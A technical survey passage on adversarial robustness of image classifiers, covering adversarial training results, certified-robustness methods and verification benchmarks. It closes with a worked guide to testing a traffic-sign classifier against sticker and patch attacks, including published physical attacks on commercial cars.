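Adversarial training takes much more computation on ImageNet's larger images, so researchers have often used fewer attack steps. Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T, a small modern convolutional network, using two steps of APGD at a limit of 4/255. They also measured its robustness under an ℓ2 limit of 2 and an ℓ1 limit of 75, neither of which was used in training. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above.

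| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, simple cropping | 64.0% | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| + convolutional stem | 64.2% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| + start from an ordinary trained network | 69.1% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 19.7% |
| + heavy augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 24.6% |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

The original stem, the first part of the network, cuts the image into separate 4 × 4 patches. Singh and colleagues replaced it with two small convolutional layers whose filters overlap. This raised robust accuracy by 11 points under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ1 but made almost no difference under ℓ∞, so an ℓ∞ test alone would have missed the main benefit.

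Heavy augmentation distorts, mixes and partly erases the training images. Training with it failed when the network started from random weights, but worked when it started from an ordinary trained network. Weight averaging had little or no effect, unlike on CIFAR-10.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained a transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation needed, they first trained on small images with weak attacks, mostly of one or two steps, and then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

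The network reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses. The previous best network reached 59.6%, and the new one took about 12 times as much computation. Although the new network was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, it reached 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks. The May 2026 leaderboard does not include this network, so the leaderboard's top score of 59.68% understates what researchers have achieved.

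Wang and colleagues also compared convolutional networks and transformers under 20-step PGD. When trained on ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 54.2%, compared with 52.5% for a transformer of similar size. When 400 million web images were added, a larger transformer reached 62.2% and a larger ConvNeXt 58.5%. As on CIFAR-10, the ranking of designs depends on the amount of training data.

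### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wu and colleagues' large transformer has the highest of these CIFAR-10 results, more than a point above the leaderboard's best network. They also trained a WideResNet for comparison. The last two rows come from work on training with less compute. All the results are for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, tested with AutoAttack.

| Source | Network | Training attack | Clean | Robust |
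|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2, a transformer | TRADES, 10 steps | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Wu and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 92.47% | 67.42% |
| Pan | ResNet-18 | one step, with resets | – | 50.45% |
| *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* | WideResNet-28-10 | lᵖ-FGSM, one step | 79.81% | 42.43% |

The transformer trained for 10,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. If an epoch is the usual 50,000 images, it processed 500 million samples, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' record network. After 2,000 epochs, a smaller transformer was only 0.6 points ahead of a WideResNet-70-16, so the larger transformer's lead depends on very long training. Wu and colleagues also used a different method for updating the weights, but it raised the WideResNet's score by only 0.1 points.

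*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component to existing networks, including WideResNet-34-10, and tests them with FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a 30-step Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. It reports higher robust accuracy and a modest loss of clean accuracy. AutoAttack has been least reliable on networks with added components, as in the cases of the neural ODE and MeanSparse, so a test using an attack designed for this component would be more convincing.

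*EasyRobust* (2025), a paper on a software toolkit, tested its ImageNet networks with AutoAttack at 4/255 on RobustBench's 5,000 images. Its adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 8.7 points more robust accuracy and 9.5 points more clean accuracy than one trained with one-step FGSM. One-step training can therefore lower both kinds of accuracy considerably on large images, even when it does not collapse.

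*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of existing robust ImageNet networks under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 randomly chosen images. That sample is too small to separate networks that rank close together on the leaderboard.

### Training against several norms

A network trained against one norm is often weak under another. To cover several, a designer can widen the inner maximum:

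min_θ E[ max_i max_{δ ∈ S_i} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Each S_i is the set of changes allowed under one norm. The program attacks every training image once per norm and trains on the attacked version with the highest loss. It could instead train on all of them and average the losses, but an average can hide a weakness. For example, losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.6 average 0.7, although the third attack is clearly succeeding.

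Running a ten-step attack under each of three norms takes as much computation as 60 forward passes, compared with 20 for one norm. A whole training step then takes about 63 instead of 23, or 2.7 times as much. Maini and colleagues proposed building a single change to each image instead. At every step, their attack tries a move under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most, which needs fewer backward passes than running three separate attacks.

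Singh and colleagues also note that a network trained on several norms is less robust under each one than a network trained on that norm alone. In Scionis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ranking, the network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks likewise ranked below the best single-norm network under each of those norms. This is partly because the solutions that work best differ between norms, as pixel thresholding on MNIST showed.

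On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues' stem and Wang and colleagues' larger scale both raised accuracy under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks without any training on those norms, which suggests a partial defence that avoids the added computation of such training. But even the billion-weight network was 24 points less accurate under ℓ1 than under ℓ∞ at the limits used, so a designer who expects attacks that concentrate on a few pixels still has reason to train against them.

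## Proved lower limits on robustness

Attacks give an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, and mathematical proofs can give a lower one. This lower limit is called certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any error within the perturbation limit. The network may also be robust on images for which the proof fails, so its true robust accuracy can be higher than its certified accuracy.

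RobustBench gives both figures for a five-layer convolutional network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020). These are the results for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified before any attack | 5,527 |
| Broken by AutoAttack | 1,209 |
| Neither broken nor proved robust | 40 |
| Proved robust | 3,224 |

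The network's robust accuracy is therefore between 32.24% and 32.64%, so no future attack can lower the measured figure by more than 0.4 points. The top network on the same list has no certified figure, so its true robust accuracy could be much lower than its measured one.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates the range of values each neuron can take while the pixels vary within the limit. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the calculation, which goes through the network one layer at a time:

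1. Compute each neuron's weighted sum at the centre of its input ranges.
2. Multiply the absolute value of each weight by the distance its input can move, and add the results. The weighted sum can move this far in either direction.
3. Replace negative values at either end of the range with zero, as the layer itself does.
4. Use the resulting ranges as inputs to the next layer.

Take an invented network with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5. With a limit of 0.1, each can vary from 0.4 to 0.6. The network has two neurons:

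a = max(0, x₂ − x₁ + 0.5)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The true class's logit exceeds the other class's by a − b − 0.25. On the original image, a is 0.5 and b is 0, so the difference is 0.25.

| Neuron | Centre of the sum | Range of the sum | Range after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| b | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

The lowest lead these ranges allow is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.15, which is negative, so IBP cannot prove that the image is robust. But no permitted image has that lead. Neuron a reaches 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, while b reaches 0.2 only when both pixels are 0.6. IBP combines the worst value of each neuron even though they require different values of x₂.

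### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation gives a tighter bound by expressing the neurons in terms of the pixels. In the example, a is always positive, so it equals x₂ − x₁ + 0.5 exactly. Neuron b is harder because its output bends where its sum, s = x₁ + x₂ − 1, crosses zero. The method replaces b with a straight line that is never below it. The line through the two ends of the range gives

b ≤ 0.5s + 0.1

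Substituting this into the lead gives

lead ≥ 0.65 − 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.05, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. This is closer to a proof than −0.15 but still negative. The remaining error comes from the line, which gives 0.1 at that point although b is 0.

When a neuron's output helps the true class, the program needs a line below the bend instead. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network.

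### Branch and bound

A verifier can remove the error by splitting the problem where the neuron bends. In the example, there are two cases:

- If s is zero or less, b is 0. The lead is x₂ − x₁ + 0.25, which is at least 0.05.
- If s is zero or more, b equals s. The lead is 1.25 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.05.

The lead is positive in both cases, so the image is robust.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for each branch, drops the branch if the bound is positive, and otherwise splits on another neuron. With enough time, it can settle every case, but each split can double the number of branches. Thirty splits could produce more than a billion branches, although most usually end early. If the verifier reaches its time limit, the image remains undecided.

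α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, runs many of these calculations at once on a graphics processor. The α part adjusts the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent to raise the bound, and the β part adds the conditions of each branch to the bound calculation.

### Certified training

Verification works best on networks trained to be verifiable. Certified training replaces the attack used in adversarial training with bounds that give a loss at least as high as the true worst case. When that loss is low enough for a training image, the network is provably robust on that image.

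Kaulen and colleagues report that the best current methods all use interval bounds, although these are looser than linear ones. Two recent methods combine them with attacks. MTL-IBP adds the two losses:

α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss from an attack)

Raising α makes proofs easier but usually lowers clean accuracy. SABR uses PGD to find an area within the perturbation limit that is likely to contain worst-case inputs, and computes interval bounds only for a small box there. This training loss does not cover every permitted change, so a verifier has to check the trained network over the full range of permitted changes.

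In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| ℓ∞ limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
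| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the narrower network's robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wider one's is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network has lower certified accuracy, but it could still be more robust.

#### Why certified training scores lower under attack

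The CNN-7 trained for 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 57.19%, and its robust accuracy cannot be higher than that. The best adversarially trained network on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack. Certified training therefore falls behind on attack benchmarks, since the CNN-7's clean accuracy is already lower than the other network's accuracy under attack.

Loose bounds are a large part of the reason. In the two-pixel example, IBP gives a lead of −0.15 although the image is robust, so certified training would keep changing the weights unnecessarily. This training can tighten the bounds by making weights smaller or keeping neurons away from their bends, but both changes restrict what the network can learn.

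The bounds also get looser with depth. If a neuron has 27 inputs with weights of size 0.1, its range is 2.7 times as wide as each input's. Seven such layers would widen the range about 1,000 times, ignoring any part of it that the layers cut off at zero. Such loose bounds make it hard to use the deep, wide networks that do best in adversarial training.

Progress at the larger limit, 8/255, has been slow. The 2020 network had 32.24% certified accuracy, only about three points less than the CNN-7 in the table. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned four certified training methods in the same way, even the original 2018 interval method offered some of the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy at this limit. The newer methods had a clearer advantage at 2/255.

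Many published figures are also somewhat optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly tune their training settings on the test images. They did the same for comparability, but when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for tuning, the results were worse for every method. Each proof is valid for its own image, but the average overstates what to expect on new images.

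Verification also takes a lot of computation. Ladner and colleagues reported that 2,994 attempts on six networks reached the 1,000-second limit, a total of about 830 hours without an answer. Kaulen and colleagues found that a 100-second limit was enough to compare training methods on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, this limit cut the total verification time for MTL-IBP from 1,311 to 208 hours.

### Networks with a built-in bound

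Some networks limit how fast their outputs can change as the input changes, so proving robustness takes almost no extra computation. If the true class leads by m and the lead can change by at most K per unit of ℓ2 distance, no input change smaller than m/K can alter the prediction. A lead of 0.6 and a K of 1.5 give a certified radius of 0.4. With several wrong classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii calculated for each one.

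K is a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound for the whole network, but it is often too loose to be useful. Ten layers that each have a constant of 2, for example, give a bound of 1,024. Designers therefore build layers with a constant of at most 1, often from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of any change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such networks provide certificates with a single forward pass.

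In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion weights. Their network replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, because a single-channel convolution preserves length exactly only if it just shifts the channel, reverses its sign, or does both.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, because it needs no bounds on individual neurons. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. The smoothed classifier's prediction is the class that would win with unlimited copies.

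Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use the standard procedure:

1. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Classify 100 noisy copies and choose the most common class.
2. Classify 10,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit p for the class's true vote share. The calculation gives a limit above the true share at most 0.1% of the time.
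4. If p is above one half, certify the radius below. Otherwise, give no answer.

The certified ℓ2 radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

The formula comes from the worst possible classifier with that vote share. Suppose an attacker moves the image a distance r in some direction. Of all classifiers that give the chosen class a share p of the votes, the one that loses the most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move. The distance from the original image to that boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p), because a share p of the noisy copies falls on the near side. After the move, the vote share is

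Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same vote share loses no more votes, so the radius is valid for it too. A theorem published by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter in 2019 gives a slightly more general formula, which also uses the runner-up's vote share.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier assigns 9,000 of the 10,000 copies to the same class. The lower confidence limit is about 0.89, and Φ⁻¹(0.89) is 1.23, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.23, or about 0.31. With σ at 0.5, the same count would give a radius of 0.61, but stronger noise usually makes the copies harder to classify.

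The number of copies also limits the certified radius. With σ at 0.25, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.80 with 10,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000.

#### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still misclassify an altered image when used without the vote. Unlike defences that use randomness to disrupt an attacker's gradients, smoothing has a guarantee that holds however the attacker finds the change.

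Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 of them could include about ten false ones. A deployed system can also count only a finite number of votes, so it may occasionally give no answer or pick the wrong winner. A certificate does not show that the predicted class is correct, so certified accuracy counts only images whose known true class matches the prediction.

An ℓ2 certificate gives little protection against ℓ∞ changes, since covering the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

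Voting also makes smoothing slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, using up to 100,000 copies of each, takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image.

### Certified accuracy by norm and limit

The table gives recent results for the three approaches. The ℓ∞ rows are the CNN-7 results above, the Lipschitz rows come from Hu and colleagues, and the ℓ2 smoothing rows come from Hedayatnia and colleagues. The ℓ1 result is an older baseline quoted in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

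| Dataset | Limit | Approach | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | certified training | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | certified training | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 108/255 (0.42) | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | smoothing | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 1.0 | smoothing | 75.2% | 46.6% |
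| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 1.0 | smoothing | – | 59.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz network | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | Lipschitz network | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | smoothing | 79% | 64% |

On ImageNet at a limit of 1.0, smoothing certifies almost three times as many images as the Lipschitz network. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of almost five points, but the difference is much larger than that. One advantage of smoothing is that it can use a large, ordinary classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a transformer, after a diffusion model has removed most of the noise from each noisy copy of an image. They train the transformer on the noise patterns that the diffusion model handles worst.

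The CIFAR-10 tests used a convolutional ResNet-110 and 500 images. An older method, SmoothAdv, is still slightly better at a limit of 0.5, with 63.4%.

The leading Lipschitz networks have no convolutions, but convolutional ones score almost as well. With generated training images, the convolutional BRONet reaches 78.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255 and 54.5% at 108/255. On ImageNet, it reaches 40.7% at 36/255.

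For ℓ∞ limits, researchers usually test certified training on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and smaller images, rather than on ImageNet. The best network that Ladner and colleagues list has 28.35% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet at a limit of only 1/255.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* also proposes its own method and reports 85.0% for it at the same ℓ1 limit of 1.0, compared with 59.4% for the baseline. However, the method calculates the effect of the noise using a local linear approximation of the network. Its figures are comparable with the others only if the certificate also accounts for the error in that approximation.

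### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. In each task, a program must determine whether a network has a stated property, such as robustness around one image. It earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers run all the programs on machines of equal cost and scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best program gets 100.

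*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The July 2026 competition had 13 programs and 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two people developed in only two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 2,278.6 points.

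The table shows results on three image benchmarks with convolutional networks. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that runs PGD and then tries linear relaxation, without branch and bound. Each cell gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Tasks | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127, 33 | 125, 33 | 0, 33 |
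| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 139, 38 | 139, 39 | 0, 35 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 27, 11 | 22, 11 | 0, 11 |

These counts are not certified accuracies, because the designers chose difficult images. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they removed the images that basic linear relaxation could prove robust. That explains much of SuperSimple's failure, and SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor. The other two programs' proofs still show how much branch and bound can add.

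Verifiers can also give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 programs, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but networks run with rounded numbers, so a result very close to the decision boundary can depend on the software. A proof is harder to check than a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope that a future competition will require programs to produce proofs that other software can check.

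### Finding errors that an attack missed

A verifier can also show that an attack is too weak. Once branch and bound has fixed which side of its bend each neuron is on, the network is linear within that branch, and the verifier can calculate the lowest lead exactly. If that lead is negative, the pixel values that produce it are an adversarial example. Because the verifier searches the whole permitted region, it can find errors that a gradient attack would not reach from its starting points.

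One VNN-COMP benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains small networks with counterexamples deliberately hidden from attacks such as PGD. SuperSimple's PGD attack found none in 60 tasks, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. A tester who relied on that attack would have counted all 45 cases as robust.

PGD did much better on the networks that were not built to defeat it. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as the two leading programs. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 35 and Vibecheck found 39, so it missed at least four. The CIFAR-100 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the designers had deliberately kept a small group of images with adversarial examples. If they had found any of those examples with an attack, PGD would easily find them again.

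## Testing a network before it is deployed

A leaderboard score measures a network's performance on public images perturbed within a fixed limit. Developers putting a classifier into a product need to know what an attacker could do to the whole system and how much harm would follow.

### Threat models for a traffic-sign classifier

In an invented example, a program in a car finds a road sign in the camera picture, cuts it out and resizes it to 64 × 64 pixels. A convolutional network assigns the cut-out to one of 43 classes. A detector then checks whether the cut-out is suspicious. If the detector rejects it, the car ignores the camera and relies on its map.

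The developers first write down whom they are testing against.

| | Small-norm attacker | Expert with a sticker | Outsider with a sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | the network, preprocessing and detector | the same | only public networks |
| May change | every pixel value, by up to 4/255 | up to 10% of the sign's area | up to 10% of the sign's area |
| Wants | any wrong class | a dangerous wrong class | a dangerous wrong class |

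The small-norm attacker is mainly useful for measuring robustness and comparing it with published results, because a vandal cannot alter each pixel value separately. The sticker attackers are closer to the real danger. Their goals should be specific mistakes, because reading a stop sign as a speed limit is much worse than reading a 50 limit as 60. The developers can then run a targeted attack for each dangerous pair of classes.

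### The test, step by step

1. *Measure the undefended network.* Record clean accuracy for each class, using images from the cameras, roads and weather that the car will meet. Attack this network too. An attack that cannot break an undefended network is probably faulty.
2. *Run standard attacks.* AutoAttack covers the ℓ∞ limit, and a minimum-norm attack gives the whole robustness curve. The stickers need an attack of their own.
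3. *Check whether the attacks failed.* Look for the warning signs of gradient masking, and compare the results with a black-box attack.
4. *Attack the whole pipeline.* Alter the camera picture before the program crops and resizes it, and include the detector in the attack's loss. Count an attack as successful only if the network is wrong and the detector accepts the image. Record rejections separately.
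5. *Repair the system*, for example by training the network on the attacks that worked.
6. *Retest.* Design new attacks against the repaired system, and use images that played no part in the repair.
7. *Record what remains.* List the attacks that still work, the results for each class, the limits and software versions, and the kinds of change that nobody tested.

In step 2, the choice of software matters as well as the choice of attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn against using ready-made attack code without checking it, especially in safety-critical or regulatory work. A certificate may be worthless if it relies on a robustness figure produced by a weak implementation of an attack.

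The next table gives invented results for the expert with a sticker, on 1,000 images.

| System | Stickers | Correct | Rejected | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | none | 98% | – | 2% |
| Undefended network | designed against the network | 40% | – | 60% |
| + detector | the same stickers | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| + detector | designed against both | 41% | 4% | 55% |
| + detector, retrained network | designed against both | 82% | 6% | 12% |

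The detector stopped only stickers whose designer did not know about the detector. If the developers had ended their tests at the third row, they would have wrongly believed that it had nearly solved the problem. Most of the real improvement came from retraining.

Rejections can also cause harm. If the map does not show a temporary stop sign, an attacker who gets the camera image rejected achieves as much as one who gets it misread.

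### Results that should stop deployment

The network should not be deployed if an attack within the threat model causes a dangerous error and nothing else in the car would prevent the harm. It also should not be deployed if the developers cannot explain a warning sign from step 3, because they then have no usable estimate of its robustness.

An average error rate can hide a dangerous weakness in one class. If 50 of the 1,000 test images show stop signs, a network with a 12% error rate could misclassify all 50. An attacker can choose which sign to put a sticker on, so the error rate for the weakest safety-critical class matters more than the average.

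No single robust accuracy would be a sensible pass mark for all networks, because the harm from mistakes differs. A program that sorts holiday photographs may be acceptable with no robustness at all, while a car that misreads one attacked stop sign in ten may not be. Robust accuracy also depends on the norm and limit used in the attack, and Scionis and colleagues found that changing the limit changed the ranking of the networks. Because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robustness, a network that passes today could fail next year under a better attack.

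A pass mark could make the system less safe. Suppose that retraining lowers clean accuracy from 98% to 96%, and that one sign in 10,000 carries an adversarial sticker. Among a million signs, retraining would prevent about 43 errors caused by stickers and add about 20,000 errors on signs without them. It would be worthwhile only if the errors caused by stickers were several hundred times as harmful on average as the others. The developers might do better to look for a repair that reduces clean accuracy less, or to add a second source of information.

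### Stickers, rotations and colour shifts

Small-norm tests leave out many changes that are easy to make in the street. A sticker can alter a small area by any amount, so it easily exceeds an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Rotating a sign by a few degrees also exceeds the limit, and evening light can shift every colour by more than the limit allows.

Rotations and shifts are simple to test because only a few numbers describe them. A tester can try every whole angle from −15° to 15° with every combination of five horizontal and five vertical shifts, which makes 775 versions of each image. A similar grid works for brightness and hue, and neither grid requires gradients.

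A sticker has too many possible patterns for a grid. The attacker instead looks for one pattern p that works in many photographs:

max_p E[ L(f(A(x, t(p))), y) ]

Here t changes the sticker's angle, size and lighting, A places it on the sign in image x, f is the network, L is the loss, and E is the average over images x and changes t. This is expectation over transformation again, but the attacker changes only the sticker's pixels and uses the same sticker for every x and t. Research papers usually call such a sticker an adversarial patch.

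Making good adversarial patches takes a lot of computation. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) therefore supplies ready-made ones, designed to fool several networks, and reports tests on 127 models. The patches give a quick first result, but they may miss the worst weaknesses of the network under test because they aren't adapted to it.

A patch's position also matters. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tests ten of these patches, each in three sizes, at 12,544 positions on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or about 19 billion combinations. The largest patch, at 50 × 50 pixels, covers 5% of the image. A map of the results can show where a network is most vulnerable, although a vandal can only put a patch on the sign itself.

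### A patch benchmark with real road signs

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a more realistic test from 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, they worked out how a flat patch would look from the camera's angle. They then estimated a contrast α and a brightness β from the sign's pixels, and replaced each patch value P with αP + β. To check the method, they compared its output with photographs of real patches on 44 signs.

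The tests used object detectors, which have to find the sign as well as classify it. The attacker knew the detector and made one patch for each of 100 kinds of sign, using five images of that kind. The table shows how often a detector missed a sign or misclassified it. On a 36-inch stop sign, the small patch would cover about 9% of the surface and the large pair about 37%.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | YOLOF | YOLOF, adversarially trained |
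|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 3.1% | 18.5% | 21.0% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 3.8% | 33.7% | 22.5% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 6.1% | 42.7% | 27.1% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 13.9% | 72.8% | 57.7% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks are less effective than people had believed, and that adversarial training may be enough to stop them. Simpler tests had exaggerated the danger. In an 11-class version of the benchmark, the small patch succeeded against the undefended Faster R-CNN on 73.1% of computer-drawn signs but only 39.2% of real ones. Lighting explained much of the gap, since the success rate on that detector was 14 points higher without the lighting adjustment.

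However, the small effect in the main test may be partly due to a weak attacker. In the 11-class version, the attacker could use 50 images to design each patch, and the small patch raised Faster R-CNN's miss rate from 20.2% to 50.5%, a much larger increase than in the table. The two versions also use different classes, so the number of images may not be the only cause of the difference. But a real attacker could easily photograph more than five stop signs.

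After adversarial training, DINO, a transformer-based detector, missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of signs with a small one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the patches used in training. When they tried patches designed for single signs and patches transferred from other detectors, the attacks' success rate stayed below 3%. They still call for more research before anyone relies on the result.

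#### Repairs against patches

PatchCleanser classifies an image repeatedly with different parts masked. The masks overlap enough that, wherever an adversarial patch of the expected size is placed, at least one mask covers it completely. If the predictions disagree, PatchCleanser adds a second mask to determine which prediction to trust. If the network classifies an image correctly under every pair of masks, PatchCleanser is guaranteed to classify that image correctly with any such patch added.

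*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser achieves 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the image. The certified accuracy does not apply if an attacker uses a larger sticker.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences for object detectors against 13 patch attacks, using 94,000 images. Attacks adapted to the defences substantially bypassed them, though complex or randomised defences held up relatively well. They also found that how accurately a defence locates the patch is a poor guide to how well it protects the detector. The detector's precision on the attacked object is a better guide, which is another reason to test the whole pipeline.

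### Printed attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's camera system in real driving. Later work suggests that such success is uncommon. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024; for the NDSS 2025 security conference).

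Wang and colleagues reproduced RP₂, SIB and FTE, three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. The attacker had no access to the cars' software, and designed the stickers using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations across the three attacks and two detectors. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 miles per hour in a sunny rooftop car park.

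| Attack | Success reported on other academic models | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, and each worked in all three drives. Only 6.67% of the combinations worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Faulty copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the lower rate, because the copies did about as well as the published versions, or better, on the original kinds of detector.

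Three drives are too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time. An attack that succeeds in half of all drives would still have a one in eight chance of failing in all three. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate counts all the sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

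#### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found that some cars store a sign once they have recognised it, which can protect them from attacks that hide signs. They showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still displayed the sign. A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

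If the car has m separate chances to recognise the sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability q, the two success rates are

hiding: q^m

appearing: 1 − (1 − q)^m

With q at 80% and three chances, a hiding attack succeeds 51% of the time and an appearing attack 99%.

Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of these formulas to re-score the hiding attacks on detectors that the attacker knew completely.

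| Attack | Average success per camera frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
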